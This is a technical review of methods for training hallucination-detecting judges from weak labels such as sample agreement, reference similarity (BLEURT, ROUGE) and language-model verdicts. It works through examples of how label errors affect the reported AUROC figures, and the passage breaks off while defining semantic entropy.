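# Semantic consistency as weak supervision for training truthfulness judges without labelled hallucinations

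## Judging truth without labelled errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually false or, when the model works from a source text, unsupported by that text. A truthfulness judge, which many papers call a hallucination detector, is a model that takes a question and an answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be true. The direct way to build one is to have people label thousands of answers as true or false and train on those labels. Because these labels are hard to get, some researchers have tried to train judges on agreement instead, for instance agreement between several answers that one model gives to the same question.

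### What a judge takes in and puts out

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, trained a judge that is given only the text of the question and the answer. It generates a few criteria, weights them, and returns a score from 1 to 10. It gave a 1 to the answer "Norway" for the question of which country held the 1948 Winter Olympics, with the remark that the games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland. The judge works from text alone because a news agency or social media platform that checks what users upload usually does not know which model wrote the text.

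Other judges also use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each next word. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations. The probes take a few milliseconds per answer, while the model takes more than four seconds to write the answer. Running a probe requires access to the inside of the model.

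Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a system can use the score to decide when to decline a question, warn the user, or look up evidence before replying. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends their detector as a safety gate in medical workflows, where the aim is to reduce the risk of a false answer rather than eliminate it.

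Most papers report the quality of a judge as its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Suppose a judge gives three true answers the scores 9, 7 and 4, and two false answers the scores 6 and 2. The true answer scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (all but 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value clearly below 0.5 means the judge tends to score false answers above true ones. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off moves, and the area under it equals the chance of ranking a random true answer above a random false one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a judge can have a high AUROC and still not give its user a sensible cut-off.

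### Why labels are scarce

Datasets of questions with known answers are plentiful, but a judge also has to learn from the wrong answers a model gives. *FaithSCAN* (2026), a work on questions about images, observes that many benchmarks supply only the correct ones. Someone must therefore generate answers with the model and mark them one by one, and a new version of the model may make different mistakes. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid manual labels altogether. Its detector is meant to adapt to model updates without new annotation.

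Paying more annotators does not fully solve the problem. Checking a summary against a long document takes reasoning over the whole document, and annotators often disagree on the verdict. Grading the severity of a hallucination is even harder. Yang and colleagues describe a rigorous human rating of severity as "almost inaccessible", since it takes domain knowledge or experts.

Human labels are hard to get for questions that people cannot answer. Farquhar and colleagues want a method that works on new questions "to which humans might not know the answer", and they connect this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. They also tested a judge trained on labelled answers, a simple classifier on the model's final activations. It performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, so even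 good human labels are less useful for kinds of questions that the annotators did not see.

### Weak supervision and WeCheck

Weak supervision replaces human labels with weak labels, which are cheap, automatically made and often right. *Wrench*, a benchmark for these methods, describes the usual process. Several rules or models, called labelling functions, each assign a noisy label to every example. Because these functions have different error rates and their labels often conflict, a label model combines the labels into one training label per example. An end model then trains on the combined labels and ideally generalises beyond them.

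*WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this recipe to fact checking before chatbots were in wide use. Its checker takes a source text and a generated text, such as a summary, and returns the probability that the source supports the generated text. This is a narrower test than truth, because a faithful summary of a false article passes. Earlier checkers had learned from related tasks or from correct sentences that programs had altered to introduce errors. To get training examples with the errors that models really make, Wu and colleagues had existing models write summaries and dialogue replies. For paraphrase, they added a ready-made set of sentence pairs.

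Three older checkers then scored every example. One generates questions and compares answers, another tests each sentence for entailment (whether one text's truth guarantees the other's), and the third is a language model that Wu and colleagues had trained on entailment data. A high score counts as a vote for "consistent", a low score as a vote against, and a middling score as an abstention. The label model assumes that checker *i* votes with probability β*ᵢ* and, when it votes, is right with probability α*ᵢ*. It estimates these probabilities without true labels, from how often the checkers agree and disagree, and then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each verdict.

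Suppose three checkers have α values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first two vote "consistent" while the third votes "inconsistent". With even prior odds, the odds for "consistent" are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6), or about 6.2 to 1, a probability of 0.86. After a filter removes examples whose probability is too uncertain, the checker being trained learns from this 0.86 rather than from a plain yes.

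WeCheck's average AUROC on nine human-labelled datasets rose from 0.803 before the weakly supervised step to 0.848 after it. The best competitor, which has 11 billion parameters to WeCheck's 435 million, reached 0.815. Replacing the label model with a majority vote still gave 0.838, so most of the gain seems to come from training on real model output with roughly correct labels, and only a little from using the label model to combine them.

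However, the method relied on human labels in two places. Wu and colleagues trained the checker on four human-annotated entailment datasets before using the weak labels, and without this step the average fell to 0.685. They also used validation data to choose some settings, such as the cut-offs for a vote. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reports that the success of weakly supervised methods relies heavily on clean validation samples, and that most of their advantage disappears when models are trained on those samples instead. This held even with as few as five clean samples per class.

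Multiplying the odds, as above, also assumes that the three checkers err independently. Two of them test entailment, and if both learned the same mistake from similar data, the calculation counts it as two pieces of evidence.

### Why agreement might track truth

WeCheck's labels come from models already trained on a related task. A more ambitious approach is to derive labels from agreement between independent answers to the same question. This assumes that a question has few right answers and many wrong ones, so independent attempts should agree more often on a right answer than on any particular wrong one.

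How strongly agreement indicates truth depends on how often attempts are right and how their errors are distributed. Suppose two independent attempts are each right with probability 0.6, and wrong attempts are spread evenly over 20 answers. Both are right with probability 0.36, and they give the same wrong answer with probability 20 × 0.02², or 0.008. When they agree, they are therefore right about 98% of the time. If all wrong attempts instead give the same answer, the probability of agreeing on it is 0.16, and attempts that agree are right only 69% of the time. If each attempt is also right with probability only 0.3, attempts that agree are wrong about 84% of the time.

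Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the premise to reasoning problems. They sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and took the most frequent final answer. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They explain that several lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while incorrect ones tend to be diverse and end in random errors. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same explanation. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied the idea to factual claims. If a model has learned about a subject, its sampled texts should repeat the same facts, while invented facts should differ from sample to sample.

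The result in mathematics is good evidence that the premise holds on average for problems of that sort, but it does not establish the independence that the argument also requires. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 has the same structure. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* calls the independence assumption "highly problematic" even for human voters. The assumption is also a problem for a language model, because all forty samples come from one model with one training history. More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's most frequent answer, but that answer can be a common misconception.

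### Five relations under one name

Researchers call all of these rather different things "consistency" or "semantic consistency". Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition, and some definitions contradict each other. Five relations matter for training a judge. The table illustrates each with the Olympics question from above.

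| Relation | What the method compares | Does the label use a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference similarity | The model's "Norway" with the dataset's "Switzerland" | Yes |
| Sample agreement | Several answers by one model to the same question | No |
| Paraphrase agreement | Answers to "Which country held the 1948 Winter Olympics?" and "Where did the 1948 Winter Games take place?" | No |
| Cross-model agreement | Answers by different models | No |
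| Logical consistency | Verdicts on "Switzerland held the games" and "Switzerland did not hold the games" | No |

The first four need a test for semantic equivalence, which is whether two texts mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. This test can be too strict. In one of their examples, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The year does not entail the full date, so the test put the answers into different groups and the model looked uncertain when it was not. Methods that need less computation score the similarity of two texts and apply a cut-off.

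Reference similarity still counts as weak supervision, because a program, rather than a person, marks the model's answers. Salehmohamed and colleagues first check whether the response contains the known answer as a string. If it doesn't, they compare the two texts with a similarity model and accept the response if the similarity score is at least 0.72. They also collect a verdict from a second language model, which their main experiments use for training. All such labels require someone to have written down the right answer or a reference text beforehand, so they save people the work of marking errors but are unavailable for questions that nobody has answered.

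*SAC3* (2023) describes the typical procedure for measuring sample agreement. The model gives one answer at a low temperature, a setting that keeps its output close to the most probable words, and then several more at a higher temperature. A score near 0 means that the extra answers support the first one, and a score near 1 means that they conflict with it. According to Novikova and colleagues, a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is, because it leads to words that the model would not normally produce.

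Logical consistency differs from the other kinds because it relates statements that do not mean the same thing. The survey lists several forms. The simplest requires a model to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Another requires a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z to accept that X implies Z.

A method that creates its labels without known answers normally still needs known answers for testing, because computing an AUROC requires knowing which answers are true. *FaithSCAN* and the work on mixture-of-expert detectors also compare their automatically generated labels with human judgements.

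### When label errors average out

To see how much damage wrong labels do, suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are right. The model repeats 90% of the right answers across samples and 20% of the wrong ones. The labelling rule treats repeated answers as true.

| | Repeated: label "true" | Not repeated: label "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 240 | 300 |
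| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The rule labels 870 answers correctly. Of the 690 answers it labels "true", 60 are false, or about 9%. Used directly as a score, the rule has an AUROC of 0.85. The 9% error rate is this low because the questions are fairly easy. If only 200 of the 1,000 answers were right and the repetition rates stayed the same, the rule would label 180 right and 160 wrong answers "true", so 47% of its "true" labels would be false, although the AUROC would still be 0.85.

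The effect of the 130 wrong labels on a judge depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose first that they are random, so that nothing in the judge's input distinguishes the 60 repeated errors from the other 240. If a kind of answer is right with probability *q*, it is labelled "true" with probability 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.7*q*, which rises with *q*. A judge that learns this probability from enough examples, without memorising individual ones, ranks the kinds of answer in the same order as a judge trained on perfect labels would, and it can be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

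Suppose instead that the 60 all repeat popular myths. These are systematic label errors because they follow a pattern, which a judge can learn as if it were truth. More data of the same kind would, if anything, make the judge more confident that myths are true. The 70 right answers labelled "false" can do similar harm. If they are mostly obscure facts, the judge learns to label obscure facts false.

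A test against the weak labels cannot reveal that a judge has copied their mistakes, because copying them raises its score. A judge that has copied every mistake agrees with all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly accurate judge agrees with only 870 because the other 130 are wrong.

Whether an error is random also depends on the judge's input. A judge that reads only text may be unable to tell which wrong answers the model would repeat. A probe on the model's activations may well be able to, if the activations reflect how settled the answer is, and it can then reproduce errors that would be random for a text-only judge. The labelling method also introduces patterns. The string search of Salehmohamed and colleagues, for example, would accept "It was Norway, not Switzerland" because it contains "Switzerland".

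Yang and colleagues model this problem by treating the weak label as an increasing function of the true severity plus an error term, which covers both chance and systematic gaps in knowledge. Their guarantee for the judge's ranking assumes that the error term never exceeds a fixed size. Verifying that assumption would require knowing the true severity, which they call almost inaccessible.

A model's sampled answers sometimes agree on something false. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad, and later work has studied self-consistent errors, which are false answers that a model gives in every sample. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found that semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over distinct meanings, was slightly higher for correct answers than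 for hallucinated ones, when it should have been lower. Cherif attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrasing their correct answers in more varied ways. The benchmark covers only 150 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Cherif corrected for it by reversing the scores, which was possible because the correct answers were known.

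## A judge trained on similarity to reference answers

Yang and colleagues trained their text-only judge on labels based on the similarity between a model's answer and a reference answer, which is a correct answer that people have verified. They call the method Human-like Criteria Probing for Hallucination Detection (HCPD) and describe this training signal as "weak supervision from semantic consistency".

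### How the judge reaches a score

The judge is Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt sets out five general criteria (factual accuracy, logic, precise wording, social fairness and chronology) with a scoring guide for each. For every question and answer, the judge derives more specific criteria, gives them weights that add up to 1, and scores the answer on each from 1 to 10. The overall score is the weighted sum *s* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*.

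In the 1948 Winter Olympics example, where the answer was "Norway", the judge gave factual grounding a weight of 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision 20% each. It marked the country as wrong and the answer as vague, but found no problem with the chronology. Its overall score was 1. Under the prompt's scoring guide, a faultless chronology earns 9 or 10, so the weighted sum should have been at least 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6. The judge can depart from the formula because the prompt's output format requires only weighted criteria, an analysis and a final number, which the language model writes itself. A score of 1 is better than 2.6 here, but the departure means that the score is not calculated from the criteria, which serve only as commentary on it.

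Because a language model's output varies between runs, HCPD evaluates each answer five times and averages the scores. This takes about 1.1 seconds per answer.

### From similarity to a label

For each training question, the model under study wrote nine answers at a temperature of 0.5, which was meant to produce a range from correct to clearly wrong. BLEURT, a program that scores how well a text matches a reference, supplied their labels. The reference answer was added as a tenth example with the top label, 10.

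Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT from BERT, an early language model, and trained it on many synthetic examples and then on human ratings of text quality. The weak labels in HCPD therefore draw on human judgement through both the reference answers and these ratings, although nobody looks at the answers that the judge learns from.

Yang and colleagues convert each similarity to a label by multiplying it by 10 and rounding down, with a minimum of 1, so 0.63 becomes 6 and 0.04 becomes 1. They describe the training as free of ground-truth labels, which is true only of hallucination labels, since every training question still needs a human-verified answer. Once trained, the judge needs no reference and can score answers to questions that nobody has answered.

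### Training with GRPO

The weak label gives the right final number for an evaluation but not the right criteria or analysis, so there is no model evaluation for the judge to copy. Yang and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The judge writes evaluations, each evaluation earns a reward, and training makes the kinds that earn more reward more likely. If the judge's score is *s* and the weak label is *l*, the reward is

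*r* = 1 − |*s* − *l*| / 9.

The largest possible gap between two scores is 9, so the reward ranges from 0 to 1. An evaluation without a readable score gets a reward of 0.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question and answer, the judge generates a group of evaluations. GRPO calculates each evaluation's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that evaluation's reward. It then adjusts the judge to make evaluations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

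Suppose the weak label is 2 and four evaluations give scores of 1, 2, 5 and 9. Their rewards are 0.89, 1, 0.67 and 0.22, which average 0.69. The advantages are +0.19, +0.31, −0.03 and −0.47, so training favours the first two evaluations and discourages the last most strongly. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the second model that PPO, an older algorithm, needs to estimate the expected reward. GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows as the judge moves away from the original Qwen model, which helps preserve the quality of its text.

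The reward depends only on the final score, so the training does not directly encourage accurate explanations. In this example, an evaluation with a score of 2 would receive the same reward whether its analysis was correct or false.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested HCPD on four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SciQ (school science), NQ Open (real Google queries) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). They trained on three quarters of each set, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. On answers by Llama-3.1-8B, HCPD had an average AUROC of 0.882. The best competitor was SAPLMA, a supervised probe on the answering model's activations, with 0.780. Semantic entropy reached 0.732, and CCS, which searches activations for a truth signal without labels, reached 0.654. Results were similar on answers by Qwen-3-8B, with 0.896 for HCPD and 0.795 for SAPLMA.

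HCPD's lead varies a lot between datasets. On Llama's answers, it beat the best competitor by 0.142 on NQ Open and 0.087 on CoQA. On SciQ the difference was 0.004, far less than the variation between splits.

Yang and colleagues compared three stages on TriviaQA to find out where the performance comes from. Self-evaluation, which asks a model how likely its own answer is to be correct, had an AUROC of 0.561. Prompting the judge to use weighted criteria, without training it, gave 0.665, and training it with GRPO gave 0.863. The first two stages differ in model as well as prompt, since self-evaluation uses the model that wrote the answer and the criteria prompt goes to Qwen-2.5-7B. The comparison also lacks a judge trained with GRPO but without criteria, so it is unclear how much the criteria still contribute after training.

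About two thirds of the total rise came from GRPO. The TriviaQA training set has only about 2,500 questions, too few to have taught the judge many of the facts it needed for the test questions. The judge may have learned to make better use of the knowledge already in Qwen, and it may also have learned which kinds of answer BLEURT tends to score highly. Either would raise an AUROC computed from BLEURT labels, so that measure alone can't separate the two.

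Another experiment replaced the graded reward with a yes-or-no one. AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.791 on TriviaQA and from 0.901 to 0.518, close to guessing, on CoQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about severity, which is plausible for TriviaQA. However, a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts and gets 80% of them right in each class has an AUROC of 0.8, so the loss of gradation alone does not explain the near-chance result on CoQA. Training on CoQA probably failed. With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of evaluations that all reach the same verdict, because every reward then equals the average. If the judge starts giving nearly every answer the same verdict, training can therefore do little to correct it.

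Since HCPD takes only text as input, Yang and colleagues could apply it to answers from models not used in its training. They trained the judge on TriviaQA answers by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on answers by six other models. AUROC ranged from 0.789 for Qwen-3-8B to 0.934 for LLaMA-2-13B, and HCPD beat the three competing trained detectors on all six. But a judge trained on NQ Open answers by Qwen-3-8B reached only 0.601 on answers by Qwen-2.5-14B, below SAPLMA's 0.689.

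The judge often did better on older models than on the one it was trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that older models' hallucinations are easier to spot because these models write less fluently. Alternatively, their answers may differ more in length or format, and BLEURT's scores may depend on those differences.

Performance also held up when Yang and colleagues tested judges on datasets they weren't trained on, though it dropped modestly on CoQA. With Qwen-3-8B as the answering model, a judge trained on CoQA did better on each of the other three datasets' test questions than the judge trained on that dataset.

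### The same metric in training and testing

Yang and colleagues label a test answer as true if its BLEURT similarity to the reference is above 0.5 and as a hallucination if it is below. They train the judge on the same similarity score, expressed on a ten-point scale. The AUROC of 0.882 therefore measures how well the judge predicts the BLEURT-based labels without seeing the reference. As in any test against weak labels, reproducing the systematic errors in those labels raises the judge's score.

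Yang and colleagues also report results for Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers with labels from two other sources. ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference, and DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compares each answer with the reference and grades it from 1 to 10.

| Detector | AUROC with BLEURT labels | With ROUGE labels | With DeepSeek-V3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCPD | 0.863 | 0.892 | 0.804 |
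| SAPLMA | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.800 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.714 |
| CCS | 0.782 | 0.829 | 0.525 |
| Perplexity | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.538 |

HCPD's lead over SAPLMA shrinks from 0.077 with BLEURT labels to 0.004 with DeepSeek labels (80.42% against 79.99%), which is within the variation between splits. The large lead in the main results therefore depends on BLEURT. HCPD still matches SAPLMA without needing access to the answering model's activations, which makes it useful to an outside auditor.

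Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an answer were according to the model that wrote them. It involves no training, so its scores do not depend on the labels. The drop from 0.806 to 0.538 in the perplexity row must therefore come from the labels alone, which means that BLEURT and DeepSeek-V3 disagree about many answers and that perplexity is related to what they disagree about.

Yang and colleagues retrained the judge with each alternative signal, so even the DeepSeek column does not test HCPD on independent labels. The closest test is an experiment on longer texts, in which models continued Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek-V3 supplied the test labels because BLEURT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge trained on TriviaQA scored 0.744, and perplexity scored 0.742. None of these experiments uses human labels for the answers.

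### A bound that permits any error rate

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. They first show that a low training loss keeps the judge's expected score close to the weak label on average. This is a guarantee of agreement with BLEURT. To connect it to truth, they use their assumption that the weak label's error never exceeds a fixed size, *b*. They then derive an upper limit on the probability that the judge scores a random true answer no higher than a random hallucinated one:

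P(error) ≤ P(gap ≤ 2Δ) + 4*J*′ / (Δ − *b*) + 4 exp(−(2*K*/81) × ((Δ − *b*)/2)²).

The gap is the difference in true severity between the two answers, expressed on the labels' scale. *J*′ is the training loss, which is at least as large as the judge's average distance from the weak label. *K* is the number of evaluations per answer. Δ can be any number greater than *b*, and the best choice is the value that makes the limit lowest.

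For HCPD as it was run, with *K* = 5, the limit on the probability is uninformative because it is above 1 for every choice of Δ, even in the best case for the labels, *b* = 0. Scores run from 1 to 10, so in that case the gap cannot exceed 9. If Δ is 4.5 or more, the gap is always at most 2Δ, so the first term is 1 and the last term brings the total above 1. At Δ = 4.5 the last term is 4 exp(−0.625), or about 2.1, and any smaller Δ makes it larger. A larger *b* does not help, because the widest possible gap then grows to 9 + 2*b* and the range of useful values for Δ − *b* stays the same.

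More evaluations would shrink the last term only slowly. At Δ = 2, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 150 evaluations per answer. The middle term would then be 2*J*′, so the judge's scores would also have to differ from the weak labels by well under half a point on average.

The experiments are better evidence for averaging than the theorem is. Averaging five evaluations instead of one raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.863 on TriviaQA and from 0.869 to 0.904 on NQ Open, and averaging ten added almost nothing more.

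### ROUGE and human annotators

How much the choice of metric matters depends on how often similarity labels are wrong, and measuring that requires human judgement. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) studied ROUGE-L, the variant of ROUGE that most detection papers use. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3.

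In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A model answered with a twelve-word sentence that ended with the correct year. The matching word is 1/12 of the answer and all of the reference, so the score is about 0.15 and the rule labels the answer a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words fails, even if it is correct. In another example, the wrong answer "23 episodes" shares one of its two words with the reference "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and passes.

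Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from NQ Open, and compared their judgements with those of ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini, a language-model judge. Both methods caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. Of the answers GPT-4o-mini flagged as hallucinations, 73.6% were hallucinations, compared with only 40.1% for ROUGE. These percentages fit a sample with about 70 hallucinations, of which each method caught 67. GPT-4o-mini would then have flagged about 24 acceptable answers, and ROUGE about 100.

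These error rates do not apply to ordinary answers. Janiak and colleagues wanted to study how ROUGE fails, so they picked the 200 pairs to include cases where ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, which makes failures more common in the sample than elsewhere.

Their results on complete datasets show that the disagreement is widespread. ROUGE counted 7.8% of Mistral's NQ Open answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini counted 39.0%. When the prompt contained five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the answers' format.

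This affects the evaluation of detectors, since a detector can do well by recognising the format. With ROUGE labels, the length of Mistral's answer alone had an AUROC of 0.934 on NQ Open, higher than any of the more elaborate methods in the comparison. With GPT-4o-mini's labels it had 0.634. Perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, much as it did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. (Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure. Relative to the starting value it is 31%.)

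Janiak and colleagues did not test BLEURT, but they tested BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as represented by a BERT-type model. When the prompt contained no examples, BERTScore matched GPT-4o-mini's labels less well than ROUGE did. Measuring meaning instead of wording therefore doesn't necessarily produce better labels.

HCPD's prompt asks for concise answers, which should reduce the problem, but Janiak and colleagues also asked for brevity and their models often gave long answers anyway. Yang and colleagues did not include answer length as a baseline, so it is unknown how much of HCPD's performance a word count would reproduce.

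### Faithfulness and correctness

Long answers cause trouble partly because they contain more than the reference does. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) argue that this reflects a confusion between two definitions of hallucination. They think of an answer *a* as a set of claims *c* and compare it with a set of reference answers *R*:

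- Under reference faithfulness, *a* is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* that *R* does not support.
- Under factual correctness, *a* is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* that *R* contradicts, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". "Lyon" is a hallucination under both definitions, and so is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness, because the reference does not mention the river.

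Faithfulness to the reference is a sensible criterion when a model summarises a document and should add nothing to it. For open questions with reference answers of a few words, the aim is usually factual correctness, and a label based on faithfulness penalises true statements that the reference leaves out.

Valjakka and colleagues collected three models' answers to 300 questions, 900 answers in total. One annotator labelled them all for factual correctness, using outside sources when the reference answer was not enough, and found 401 hallucinations and 499 acceptable answers. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. The table gives the total errors of several automatic labelling methods across the three models.

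| Source of labels | Acceptable answers labelled as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 63 (13%) | 195 (49%) |
| BERTScore, tuned cut-off | 146 (29%) | 123 (31%) |
| Entailment model, standard cut-off | 468 (94%) | 6 (1%) |
| GPT-5-mini, asked about faithfulness | 255 (51%) | 15 (4%) |
| GPT-5-mini, asked about correctness | 58 (12%) | 66 (16%) |

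The entailment model rejects nearly everything, because a reference of one or two words rarely entails a full sentence.

ROUGE mostly misses hallucinations here, whereas in the study by Janiak and colleagues it mostly raised false alarms. The difference comes from the cut-off. Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best matched the human labels on part of the data, which were between 0.03 and 0.10 instead of the customary 0.3. With a cut-off this low, a long answer passes if it shares a word or two with the reference. Even with these cut-offs, ROUGE mislabelled 29% of the answers, so no single cut-off makes it a good source of labels for answers of varying length.

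GPT-5-mini's errors depended heavily on how the prompt defined a hallucination. Its two rows in the table use the same answers and differ only in the prompt. GPT-5-mini rejected half of the acceptable answers when the prompt defined a hallucination as anything the reference does not support, but only 12% when the prompt stated that true additions are allowed. It also missed more hallucinations with the second prompt.

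The second prompt was longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues repeated the comparison with two short prompts that differed mainly in the definition. False alarms fell from 266 to 60 and misses rose from 13 to 67, nearly the same change as in the first comparison. They also tested the faithfulness prompt on a set of answers before and after removing the additions. The share of acceptable answers rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

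A more capable judge does not necessarily avoid the problem. With the faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 acceptable answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 84. With the correctness prompt, they rejected 76 and 54, respectively.

Valjakka and colleagues did not test BLEURT either, so its error rate in HCPD is unknown. Still, a BLEURT label comes from the same comparison with a short reference, and the rule does not check whether anything the answer adds is true.

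Some of the resulting errors should do a trained judge little harm. If BLEURT accepts "23 episodes" because the reference is "24 episodes", a judge that isn't given the reference has no pattern to learn, because the error is close to random. Low scores for long or hedged answers should do more harm, because length and hedging are visible in the text. The reference answers strengthen this pattern. They all have the top label of 10 and are written in the dataset's terse style, so the judge can learn to reward that style.

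### Labels from language-model judges

A language model that reads both the answer and the reference can recognise a paraphrase or a correct year inside a long sentence, and several recent detectors are trained on labels from such models. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's labels with the human labels of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After some samples were excluded, the two agreed on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. GPT-5 mini accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A detector trained on its labels could therefore learn to treat hedging as a sign of error. *HIVE* (2026) reports 92.5% accuracy for its automatic labels in a smaller audit of 120 examples.

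The 95.3% figure is probably too favourable for this purpose because it is based on answers that came with the dataset. In Valjakka and colleagues' audit of model-generated answers, GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotator on 86% of answers, even with the correctness prompt. Agreement was lower on longer answers.

### A probe trained on grounding labels

Salehmohamed and colleagues also use references, but their judge is a probe on the answering model's activations. The model, LLaMA-2-7B, answers questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD v2 dataset. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should decline those. An answer counts as a hallucination if the passage does not support it, so faithfulness to the reference is the right criterion. The reference here is a whole passage instead of a few words.

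Two of the framework's three signals, the string search and the similarity score, need a known answer. For questions without one, the framework checks the response for phrases such as "cannot determine" to detect whether the model declined to answer. The third signal is the verdict of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model that is given the passage, the question and the response. Salehmohamed and colleagues describe a way to combine this verdict with the other signals but leave it for future work, so the main probes learn only from Mistral's verdicts.

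Five probes of different designs were trained on 10,500 examples and tested on another 5,000. The simplest probe averages the activations over all layers and words, and had an AUROC of 0.744. The best probe first processes the words within each layer and then compares the layers, and had an AUROC of 0.858. This suggests that the information about Mistral's verdict in LLaMA's activations is spread over several layers.

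As with HCPD, it is less clear how well the probes detect hallucinations, because the test labels come from the same automatic pipeline as the training labels and nobody checked them by hand. Valjakka and colleagues found that judges of about this size agreed with people much less than large ones did, though on a different task and without testing Mistral as a judge. The probes are also specific to LLaMA-2-7B. Another model has different activations, so its developers would have to generate and label new data and train new probes.

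Salehmohamed and colleagues scored the test responses by their similarity to the known answers and got an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.42. They take the probes' higher scores as evidence for the value of activations. But an AUROC below 0.5 means that responses closer to the known answer were more likely to be labelled hallucinations, which is a reason to check the labels. Unanswerable questions could be responsible, because a response that rightly declines to answer is labelled grounded but has no known answer to resemble. The similarity scores could also have been read in the wrong direction, or Mistral's verdicts could be poor. A few hundred human labels, sampled separately from answerable and unanswerable questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

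## A probe trained to predict whether sampled answers agree

BLEURT labels need a reference answer, and grounding labels need a passage. Agreement between samples needs neither, because a program can have a model answer any question ten times and check how far the answers match. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on this signal, mainly to save computation. Answering a question takes five to ten times as much computation when semantic entropy, the measure of agreement that Farquhar and colleagues use, is also calculated. Once trained, a probe that predicts semantic entropy from a single answer avoids nearly all of this extra computation.

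### Computing semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. An entailment model then sorts them. It adds an answer to an existing group if the answer and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. With *N* answers in total and *nₖ* of them in group *k*, the estimated probability of that group's meaning is *pₖ* = *nₖ*/*N*, and the semantic entropy is

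*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*.

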